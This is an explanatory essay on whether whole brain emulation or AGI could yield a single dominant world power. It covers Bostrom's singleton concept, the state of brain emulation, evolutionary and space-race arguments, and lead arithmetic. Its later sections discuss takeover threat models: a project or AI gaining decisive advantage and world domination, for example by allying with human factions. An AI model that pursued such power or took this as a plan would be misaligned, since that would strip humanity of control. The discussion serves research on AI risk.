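# Would Whole Brain Emulation or Artificial General Intelligence Produce a Single Dominant Power?

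## The concept of a singleton and the two technologies

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and proposed the concept for thinking about humanity's long-term future. Writers on that future often connect singletons with two technologies that do not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Whole brain emulation would be software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Some of these writers think both technologies matter chiefly because either could put one agency in charge of the world.

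### What counts as a singleton

In Bostrom's definition, a singleton's top agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. But two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

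His examples include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. Others involve superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A superintelligent machine would be a singleton if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Another example is a "transcending upload", a person whose mind has moved onto a computer, become superintelligent and gone on to dominate the world.

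His remaining examples have no ruler. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to accept the same basic values, and Bostrom then counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as the "agency". Or a self-enforcing moral code might spread. Its followers must favour one another, so once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and eventually everybody joins. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide, the result is also a singleton.

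World government is therefore only one kind of singleton among many. A singleton could also contain a huge variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only guarantee security, so that hardly anyone noticed it from day to day.

According to Bostrom, everything in this mixed collection can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if all held back but no one can safely hold back alone. This allows two readings of the concept. On a strong reading, a singleton is one agent with goals and the means to enforce them. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term leans this way, saying that humanity is a singleton only if it can "behave roughly like a coherent agent". On a weak reading, any arrangement that solves global coordination problems is a singleton. Bostrom doesn't quite endorse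 the weak reading, since he writes only that all singletons have this ability, not that everything with it is a singleton. But his example of a moral code is hard to fit under the strong reading, because a moral code has no decision-maker.

Suppose five great powers had treaties that reliably prevented arms races and divided up outer space, and each power inspected the others. This arrangement would be a singleton on the weak reading, but on the strong reading it would be five agents with a contract. The weak reading also lacks a threshold, because Bostrom does not say how many global coordination problems an arrangement must solve to count as a singleton. The world's governments solved one such problem by phasing out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and nobody thinks this made the world a singleton.

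The strong reading is also imprecise, because a world republic whose elections reverse its policies every few years is not a very coherent agent. It seems most sensible to require coherence only at the top, meaning that a single procedure produces decisions and nobody can successfully defy them. By this test, the republic is a singleton and the five treaty powers are not.

### The singleton hypothesis

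Bostrom also proposes the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life that began on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He treats the question as open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

The strength of that claim depends on whether "singleton" is meant in the weak or the strong sense. Every strong singleton is also a weak one, so the weak hypothesis must be at least as probable as the strong one. Someone could consistently put the weak hypothesis well above 50% and the strong one at 5%. The weak hypothesis is also close to true of any civilisation that survives for a very long time, because its people must find some way of not destroying each other, and most such ways would count as a weak singleton. Knowing that the weak hypothesis is true would not settle who decides, whose goals prevail or whether anyone could refuse.

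Bostrom's first argument for the hypothesis is historical. People have organised themselves at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and now in multinational organisations, regional alliances and structures of international governance. If this trend continued, it would lead to a singleton.

The trend toward higher levels of political organisation is less steady than Bostrom's list suggests. Large political units also fall apart, as the Roman, Mongol, British and Soviet empires did. The number of sovereign states has risen since 1945 as colonies became independent, which is the main reason United Nations membership grew from 51 then to 193 now. Bostrom could fairly reply that his trend concerns the highest level of organisation, not the number of states. But the later steps on his list differ in kind from the earlier ones. Chiefdoms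 and nation states tax their members and fight to keep them. The United Nations can do neither, and the United Kingdom was able to leave the European Union in 2020 after giving formal notice. The recent part of the trend is therefore evidence for the weak hypothesis, while the earlier part is evidence for the strong one only up to the size of a large state.

The trend from thousands of political units to a handful could stop at a handful. Rivalry with neighbours was one cause of the trend, since bigger states could field bigger armies. If only two or three blocs remained, each would still have some reason to conquer the others, but nuclear weapons have made that step far more dangerous than any before it. A voluntary union of everyone would lack the outside enemy that helped to bind earlier unions together.

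Besides the trend, Bostrom lists forces that could help or hinder a singleton. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, improved communications and AI might help one to form, while cryptography might hinder the centralised kinds. A catastrophe could build support for one, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations, but people might resist if the drawbacks of creating one looked too great. His technological scenario bears most directly on the strong hypothesis. In it, one agency makes a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses its lead (in later terminology, a decisive strategic advantage) to stop everyone else from catching up.

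### Whole brain emulation

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes three steps for emulating a brain. Someone scans the brain in great detail, software turns the scan into a model of the brain's neurons and connections, and a computer runs the model. Bostrom thought all of this looked attainable by very roughly the middle of the century. Others disagree about how much detail the model needs. The physicist Richard Jones argues that it would have to go down to the level of molecules, which would make the project infeasible.

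*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could reproduce the writer's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, would probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

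By this standard, nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal. When they wrote, no team had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best efforts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. Work on wiring diagrams, or connectomes, is further along. Several exist for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain mapped at the level of single connections are about a cubic millimetre each, and the human piece is 0.00007% of the brain.

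The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen quickly, from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Still, a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate, cited in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, put human proofreading of a whole mouse connectome at $7 billion to $21 billion. Better AI tools have since sharply reduced such labour. The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and suggests that models of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "likely a few decades" for a human brain. These forecasts are not independent, since an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote the 2025 report. Another of its authors holds equity in Eon Systems,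 a brain-emulation company.

Most of the brain emulation news in 2026 was about flies. Eon announced that it had connected an emulation of a complete fly brain to a virtual body and planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The Decoder noted in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* that the company had released only the brain model, which came from earlier published work, and not the connection to the body. The brain-emulation foundation Carboncopies responded with an article titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a map of the male fly's whole brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far, and hobbyists soon had "fly brains" playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code where he could find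 it and found that most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that in some of them a trained controller on top of the connectome was mainly responsible for the behavior.

A stricter test followed in October. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the wiring of one female fly into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons and placed it in a simulated body, without fitting anything to the task. Across nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, the simulated fly reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connect to which, it reached 18%. The measured wiring therefore matters, but it contributes less than the 95% suggests, because a hand-written rule computed each turn from the difference in odour between left and right, and the network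 supplied only the balance between approaching and avoiding. The team also tested 15 pathways outside the body whose roles in real flies were already known, and seven behaved as expected. Some of the failures were due to features that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as electrical synapses and the brain's ongoing background activity.

Not every "digital brain" belongs on this path. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. Researchers will train it on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such imaging cannot resolve single neurons, so the result may predict brain activity well, but it will be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation.

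### AGI and takeoff

AGI is a level of ability, and its builders need not copy any brain to reach it. There is no agreed test for when a system has done so. Developers today train large networks of artificial neurons on text, images and practice tasks, adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well. By late 2026, general-purpose systems of this kind were in everyday commercial use, while emulation had not got beyond small animals. Researchers had expected this imbalance. In the early 2010s, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and 46% of respondents from AGI conferences included whole brain emulation, compared with none of the most-cited authors in AI.

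Takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence rises from roughly human level to far beyond it. It could be short if an AI system became good enough at AI research to improve its own design, and each improved version then improved itself further. Bostrom calls this recursive self-improvement. Emulation might also bring a sudden jump. As one participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* pointed out, it copies a finished technology from nature, and a half-working copy may be worth very little until it fully works.

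### Minds as software

For the singleton argument, the most important thing about emulations and AI systems is that both are software, so their owners could copy them, speed them up and edit them.

Minnick and colleagues both copied and edited their fly. They ran the same wiring as twenty flies, each with its own random input and starting conditions. When they removed the mushroom body, which flies use to learn about smells, the flies stopped finding most of the odours. In another experiment, they weakened one class of connections there, which turned approach into avoidance. They could choose those edits because decades of experiments had shown what the mushroom body does. Copying doesn't require such knowledge, which is a reason to expect that people could copy human emulations well before they could usefully redesign them.

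An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reprogrammable chip, and cites an earlier design that ran a model of a small cortical circuit 20 times faster than biological time. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that a human-scale simulation, by contrast, would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 exaflops, or 10^19 arithmetic operations a second. Duplicating the file would take few resources, but each copy running at the same time would need that much hardware.

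The main dispute is whether these properties favour one power or several. In a unipolar outcome, one dominant agent shapes events after takeoff, while in a multipolar outcome, several agents of comparable power do. Neither outcome alone settles the singleton hypothesis, because several powers might later merge or accept a common authority, and a dominant power is not yet a singleton if its rivals can still threaten it.

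## Why one power or many is held to matter most

The claim that it matters above all whether takeoff leaves one power or several relies on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only a single agency at the top can solve some of the problems on which the long-term future depends.
2. Emulation and AGI will either produce such an agency or intensify competition among many.
3. Whichever of these happens may be irreversible.
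4. Emulation and AGI therefore matter chiefly through the political order they produce.

The argument is incomplete because all three premises could be true while the political order mattered less than something else about the technologies, such as whether they kill everybody or create minds that suffer. "Chiefly" is justified only if these other effects are smaller or depend on the political order. Bostrom leans towards the second possibility when he writes that species able to solve global coordination problems may develop along very different paths from species that can't.

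### The problems on Bostrom's list

Bostrom says a good singleton could prevent arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and a race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone could have shared. It could also prevent extreme inequality, in which a state, a small group or one person gains a decisive lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of what there is. Finally, it could prevent evolution towards a future that nobody would want.

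The inequality problem differs from the others on this list because the winner in that scenario might well become a singleton. Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This is a reason to prefer one route to a singleton over another, but it doesn't show that several powers could never stop one of them from breaking away.

The record on arms races, the most familiar of these problems, is mixed. The United States and Russia have cut their nuclear stockpiles by more than 80% since the Cold War peak without sharing a government, though each still has enough warheads to destroy the other. Bostrom claims only that such problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies. The first premise is that they are unsolvable, which is a stronger claim and needs more support than the list provides. Most of that support comes from work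 on evolution and on space.

### Evolution with nobody in charge

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two futures in which technology keeps improving while everything people care about dies out. In both, emulations (which he calls uploads) compete in an open economy.

The first is a world of mindless outsourcers. An emulation might find that a specialised program does arithmetic better than it can, and later that other programs are better at planning or dealing with customers. Each task it hands over makes it more productive, and emulations that refuse to outsource lose business. The result may be a rich and complicated economy of programs that trade with one another, in which no one is conscious. Bostrom can offer this only as a possibility, because whether such a collection of programs would lack consciousness is an open question in the philosophy of mind.

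In the second future, minds remain conscious but give up play, humour, music and love, because these take time and energy and workers who go without them can do more. Such activities can also show that an animal or a person is in good shape, since a lavish display requires resources to spare and is hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that this use would preserve them for ever, because software minds might have easier ways to prove their quality, such as letting a trusted inspector examine them.

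A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources, and whatever a lineage reinvests doubles in each generation. One lineage reinvests everything. The other spends 10% on things it values for their own sake and reinvests the rest, so it grows by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2, and the ratio of its resources to its rival's shrinks by a tenth every generation. After ten generations it has grown 357-fold and its rival 1,024-fold, which leaves it with 26% of the total. The table also includes a lineage that spends only 1% and faces a rival that reinvests everything.

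| Generations | Share of a lineage that spends 10% | Share of a lineage that spends 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 47% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 27% |
| 500 | practically nothing | 0.7% |

Fifty human generations, at about 25 years each, take 1,250 years. If software minds took a month to earn the cost of a copy, 50 generations would take about four years. This is one reason to think that emulation and AGI could turn a slow pressure into a fast one.

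Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing a competition. In the first, the spending lineage's share falls but total resources grow, so it keeps getting richer, and its members might not care that somebody else is richer still. In the second, the lineages compete for a fixed stock, so the spending lineage gets poorer, and only this is plainly a disaster for the loser. If the stock is 1,000 units, the lineage that spends 10% each generation goes from 500 units to 259 after ten generations and to 5 after fifty.

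The example also makes three assumptions that favour the argument. It assumes that the spending contributes nothing to growth, although rest and play do help people to work. It also assumes that the rate of return never changes and that the spending happens in every generation. If the first lineage spent 10% only once and then reinvested everything, it would hold 47% of the total from then on.

Bostrom's remedy is to change the incentives. In the example, a 10% levy on the all-work lineage in each generation would make the two grow equally fast. The levy has to reach everybody, though, because a single untaxed lineage would eventually outgrow all the others. According to Bostrom, a singleton might be the only thing that could impose and maintain such a rule.

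### The race into space

The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) put the same kind of argument in mathematical form. He wanted to predict how colonists from any advanced civilisation would behave, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of them. His colonists travel in "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first. The colonies are independent, have different values and have been spreading for a very long time.

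Suppose a colony at the leading edge grows until it can launch 1,000 seeds, and one seed in 500 survives the journey, so each colony founds two more on average. The colonists could leave earlier, with only 500 seeds, and still replace themselves. If some do, their descendants pull ahead and become the new leading edge. The same thing can happen again as long as colonies more than replace themselves. In the end, only one seed from each colony survives on average, and the frontier moves as fast as this allows.

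In Hanson's notation, a colony delivers G = R/(C × A) surviving seeds to the next region. R is the resources it has built up for launching, C is the amount of resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If successive colonies are a distance x and a time T apart, selection favours the strategy that maximises the speed x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. A colony that used part of R for parks and concerts would have to wait longer before launching and would fall behind.

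Selection also rewards toughness to a surprising degree. If the risk of destruction is constant throughout the journey, a million seeds that travel twice as far on average before being destroyed do as well as a trillion ordinary ones. Hanson compares colonisation to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind would rather catch up with the frontier than stay and build a lasting civilisation.

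Bostrom cites the model as predicting what would happen without a singleton, which goes further than Hanson does. Hanson assumes that the colonies don't coordinate, and he leaves property rights and other forms of coordination to future research. The model therefore can't establish that only a singleton could coordinate the colonies.

He leaves out property rights because they seem hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A singleton governing from Earth would have the same difficulty, since the offenders would be several light years further on by the time it heard about a violation. It would have to settle the rules, or the colonists' values, before the first seeds left. Hanson (2008) makes a similar point about timing in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, where he writes that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during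 "a crucial era". There may be no great hurry, though, because in the two cases for which the 1998 paper could prove a result, even colonists bent on winning the race should not leave the solar system until growth here slows down.

### What a singleton would put at risk

Bostrom weighs these benefits against several disadvantages, the largest of which is that a singleton might be a bad one. States can go bad too, but if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does as well.

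If one of many states adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people may leave. It can also get new technology from abroad, and its reformers can imitate better-run societies. A bad singleton would lack these remedies because there would be no society outside it. Bostrom adds that some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force while others can still resist could be very dangerous.

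Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on the worst case, a global totalitarian state. Caplan argues that such a state could stagnate without penalty because there would be no freer country for it to fall behind, and that banning all change might even make it more secure. Assadi also cites Hanson's suggestion that organisations tend to "rot" with age, as bodies and software do, and that a world government without competitors might too.

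The harms and benefits of competition come from the same process. A badly governed state loses ground to its neighbours, and the lineage with a taste for music disappears, because each spends resources on something that does not help it compete. A singleton that removed this pressure would protect both corruption and art. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders, which would restore some comparison and imitation. But that only helps if the singleton allows it, and a bad one probably would not.

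So the first premise, even if true, doesn't show that anyone should want a singleton. It says that one is necessary for solving certain problems, and a singleton that is able to solve them may decline to, or may cause worse ones. (Whether several AI systems would be safer than one is a separate dispute.)

### Other ways to avoid a future nobody chose

Assadi offers the most systematic test of the first premise. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, but the world must end up persistently and significantly different from anything the dominant actors would have picked beforehand.

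Assadi's historical example is farming, which produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering. Farming societies could therefore support more people, and they tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, since nobody chose it.

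Any of three conditions could make such a future avoidable. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same by agreement among many actors. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. On the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, Assadi derives a lower bound on its probability:

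P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who thinks each condition has an even chance of holding if the earlier ones fail gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Someone who is 80% confident of each gets 0.8%. Assadi reduces the result further for the chance of extinction or an AI takeover. He wants to show how confident one must be before dismissing the danger, and the formula does this well. It also shows that a world government, the clearest case of a singleton, is only one of three ways to avoid the danger.

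Assadi's example of the exit by agreement is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who wanted to prevent overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the waters into numbered spots, drew lots for the starting places and moved along by one spot each day. They worked the same waters and could watch each other's boats, so no outside authority had to enforce the scheme. Great powers, however, have secrets, and they also have trouble binding themselves to agreements. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so it receives 60% of the disputed territory. The territory makes it stronger, and nothing stops it from asking for more.

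Technology might help enforce treaties. Countries could put money in escrow and forfeit it if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce the terms. But both sides would have to trust what they had built. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking code for checking nuclear warheads. The winning program looked sound but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

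The exit by agreement also brings back the ambiguity in the word "singleton". On the weak reading, any arrangement that solves global coordination problems is a singleton, including strong multilateral coordination. The first premise is then almost true by definition, but it gives no reason to prefer a single ruler to five powers with a good treaty. On the strong reading, the premise is a real claim about power, and such a treaty would be a counterexample if one is possible. Assadi admits that the boundary is blurred in practice. He isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation were in force.

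Strong defence also has precedents. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands may have kept their way of life because, for a long time, farmers could not reach them by sea. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly cut groups of galaxies off from each other. Until then, defence solves only part of the problem. Colonists in Hanson's model already have strong defence, because the first seed to land at an oasis keeps it. The wildfire of colonization still happens because they are racing for empty territory. Strong defence would let a lineage do what it liked with the stars it held, but its share of all the stars would keep falling.

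### Does competition favour bad values?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts the premise that unguided competition would destroy what people value. If he is right, there is less for a singleton to prevent.

In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, a participant proposed a singleton that would be good only at holding back evolutionary pressure and would need much less power than a world conqueror. Christiano replied that he completely disagreed with the implicit model of how the future will go and why it might contain anything of moral value. He thought such a limited singleton would not be very important, and he wasn't even sure what it would mean.

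In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) had already given his median expectation as a future much more altruistic than the present. He rejected the idea that the world is falling towards "a Darwinian attractor of cutthroat competition". In nature, new variants arise by chance and selection keeps those that reproduce. But if each generation deliberately creates the next and passes on its values, the people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it. A selfish person with money has a reason to spend it on himself while he can, whereas somebody who wants the far future to go well has a reason to invest it, and can copy any profitable strategy that a selfish competitor uses. So competition may select for patience, and many patient people could be altruists.

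In the numerical example, then, the lineage that spends 10% in every generation loses because it spends too early. Had it reinvested everything until the race was over, it would still have half the resources and could then use them as it pleased.

Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, agrees that people who are content to spend their present resources on their present values must accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. But the time for spending may never come. In the 1998 model, it never comes for anyone at the frontier, where colonists have "infinite patience" for any investment that keeps up with the wave.

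Even so, Hanson's model is more compatible with Christiano's view than its conclusion suggests. Selection determines what colonists do at the frontier, but most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind it. Colonists there keep racing only because Hanson assumes that they retain their ancestors' preferences. A lineage that raced for the sake of something else could match its rivals at the frontier, then settle down behind it and use most of its territory to serve its own values. This depends on whether a purpose can survive thousands of generations in which nobody at the frontier acts on it. Assadi thinks that unused goals might disappear, as whales' feet did when whales stopped using them. Software minds might preserve their values better if they could check them against a stored copy.

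*Should we expect the future to be good?*, a reply to Christiano, concludes that we have no principled way to put a precise probability on a good future. One concern it raises is that fanatics may care about the distant future as much as any altruist and invest as patiently. Christiano's mechanism would reward both equally, so it is a stronger reason to doubt that the future will be purely selfish than to doubt that it will be bad.

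### Steering without a single ruler

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) describes history as a series of forces, from physics through biological evolution to culture, each of which gave rise to the next without foresight. People today can steer events a little, but they lack the knowledge and coordination to choose where the world is going. The "choice transition" would be a process, like the Industrial Revolution, through which deliberate steering comes to determine which new forces emerge, perhaps permanently.

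Such steering doesn't require a single chooser. According to *The Choice Transition*, many people with different preferences could manage it if they were good enough at foreseeing problems and agreeing to avoid them, as the informed voters of a liberal democracy might. The essay also compares the transition with Bostrom's idea of a singleton. A society could go through the transition without solving all its internal coordination problems, and a singleton might have no long-term preferences and so slowly give up control. If this is right, having one power is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing the future. The essay supports this with definitions and examples, and describes its view that a transition is very likely at some point as a best guess.

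Forethought, a research organisation, adds a reason to think that many people could together achieve something that is unlikely to happen by chance. Its paper *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because designers aimed for flight. People might likewise reach a very good future by aiming for it, even if most possible futures fall far short.

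The second premise allows only two outcomes: either one agency takes charge or competition becomes fiercer. AI might centralise power, or it might make competition so fierce that no one can steer. Today a company can serve its owners' and workers' values and still make money, partly because its rivals employ people with consciences and cannot expand at will. Companies run by AI might face neither limit. But AI could also improve foresight and help many separate parties make agreements, a third outcome that the premise omits.

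The same technology may have opposing effects. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* that groups of related emulations, ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, could increase the risk of overriding human values but also make global coordination problems easier to solve. Assadi makes a similar point about digital minds in general. Competition could reshape them quickly, since they might easily copy themselves and adopt changes that suit them better to their tasks. But AGI systems need not age or die, and if their goals drifted, someone could reset them to an earlier version.

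### How much each premise has to carry

The stakes are so large because of the third premise, which is more plausible for some outcomes than for others. Assadi gives two ways competition could have permanent effects. If technology stops advancing, the most competitive practices at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what people want, so that those who later gained the power to choose would choose differently. The second is more worrying, because forming a singleton afterwards would not undo it.

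A world of many powers can still become a world of one, so a multipolar outcome is not final in the way a stable singleton would be. But a singleton might not last either. Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life.

Selection may also act more slowly than the theory suggests. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage, yet their rivals have not displaced them. He thinks technology has been changing too fast for selection to finish at any one level. If so, the pressure that Bostrom and Hanson describe would be strongest after technological progress had slowed, and there could be a long time to prepare for it.

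The argument depends most on the first premise. Without it, the other two would still describe a large and lasting change, but whether people could coordinate well enough would matter more than the number of powers. Five powers might do so while a careless singleton failed. The argument needs the strong reading of the premise, which has little support. Bostrom says only that some problems may be unsolvable without a singleton, and Hanson's model leaves coordination out. Assadi, who takes the danger of an evolutionary future seriously, thinks that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government.

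## How large a lead AGI or emulation could give one project

A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for complete world domination. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one machine intelligence project could get that far ahead of the others. A cautious or ethical leader might never use such an advantage. Whether any project gains one depends mainly on how long its followers lag behind it and how fast capability grows in that time.

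### What widens or narrows the gap

In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their closest followers. A follower six months behind will go through nearly all of a ten-year takeoff alongside the leader, but if takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish before the follower starts. KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter describes an intermediate case in which progress keeps accelerating, so a follower can begin takeoff before the leader's is over and still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

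Other factors affect the gap between leader and followers, however fast development is. Followers can pick up ideas from publications, spies and employees who change jobs. A government may regulate the leader or seize its gains. But a leader that is far enough ahead may find it easy to stay there, and reliably loyal AI workers would not leave with its secrets.

Secrecy is easier for small projects. Bostrom thinks any route to superintelligence other than AI would probably need a large project, which governments could easily monitor. An AI project might be small if most of the necessary insights were already public and a few people just had to combine them. Outsiders would find it hard to trace a small project whose founders meant it to be secret from the start.

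### From a lag to a ratio

Suppose a leader and a follower both double their capability in a time D, and the follower trails by a lag L. Whatever level the leader has reached, the follower needs another L/D doublings to get there, so:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/D)

A four-month lead makes a project 26% more capable than a rival if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. The table gives the ratio for other cases, counting a month as 30 days.

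| Doubling time | One-month lag | Four-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Four months | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| One month | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| Nine days | 10 | about 10,000 | about 1 trillion |

If two projects' capabilities grow exponentially at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant, so the leader's relative lead doesn't grow over time. For this ratio to be meaningful, capability has to be something countable, such as the amount of useful work a project can do in a day. A system that scores twice as high on a test can't necessarily do twice as much work.

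In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

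A four-month lead becomes a 10,000-fold advantage only if the leader's capability doubles about every nine days for the whole four months, since a factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. Even then, the leader would not outproduce the rest of the world. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, and world output was around $80 trillion when Christiano wrote in 2014. He said that this gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of the total, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

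But the result depends heavily on the starting budget. A project with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. That is 6.6 doublings, so a four-month lag would be enough if capability doubled every 18 days. Leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, which somewhat weakens the objection.

Econlib (2008) quotes a forecast with doubling times this short. Hanson estimated that if a new transition in growth followed the pattern of farming and industry, the world economy would double every week to every month. At those rates, 13.3 doublings take between three and thirteen months. But Hanson was forecasting the growth of the whole economy, including the leader's competitors. As KatjaGrace pointed out in the comments, until an AI is responsible for most of its own improvement, most of that improvement comes from the rest of the world,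 which suggests that the rest of the world is improving quickly too.

### Winning without outproducing the world

A participant in the same discussion objected that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it. It might need to overpower only a small part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it might steal wealth faster than the rest of the world could create it.

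Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought AI looked more suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He also thought others were more likely to confiscate an AI company's assets than to lose their own to it. But he granted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict if the world were completely unprepared.

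Another participant mentioned Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Others answered that the Spaniards had brought diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity, and that many local enemies of both empires had joined the Spanish side. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought the alliances made the comparison better, because an AI could also find allies, for example by advising one side in a war between human factions. The conquests are good evidence that a small force can win without anything like a 10,000-fold advantage in production, though they help little in estimating how large a technological lead it needs, since nobody can say how the Spaniards would have fared without the allies and the epidemics.

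The arithmetic also leaves out surprise. Christiano described a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90% because AI research suddenly becomes the most valuable thing in the world. This could only happen if hardly anyone saw the change coming, because investors and governments who did would buy or seize such assets beforehand. A hidden lead is dangerous for a similar reason. Followers can spend more, spy harder or join forces if they know they are four months behind, but they won't if they think they are level.

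### Growth in one project or in the whole economy

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent much of late 2008 arguing about whether one project could improve faster than all others combined. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI's very rapid self-improvement.

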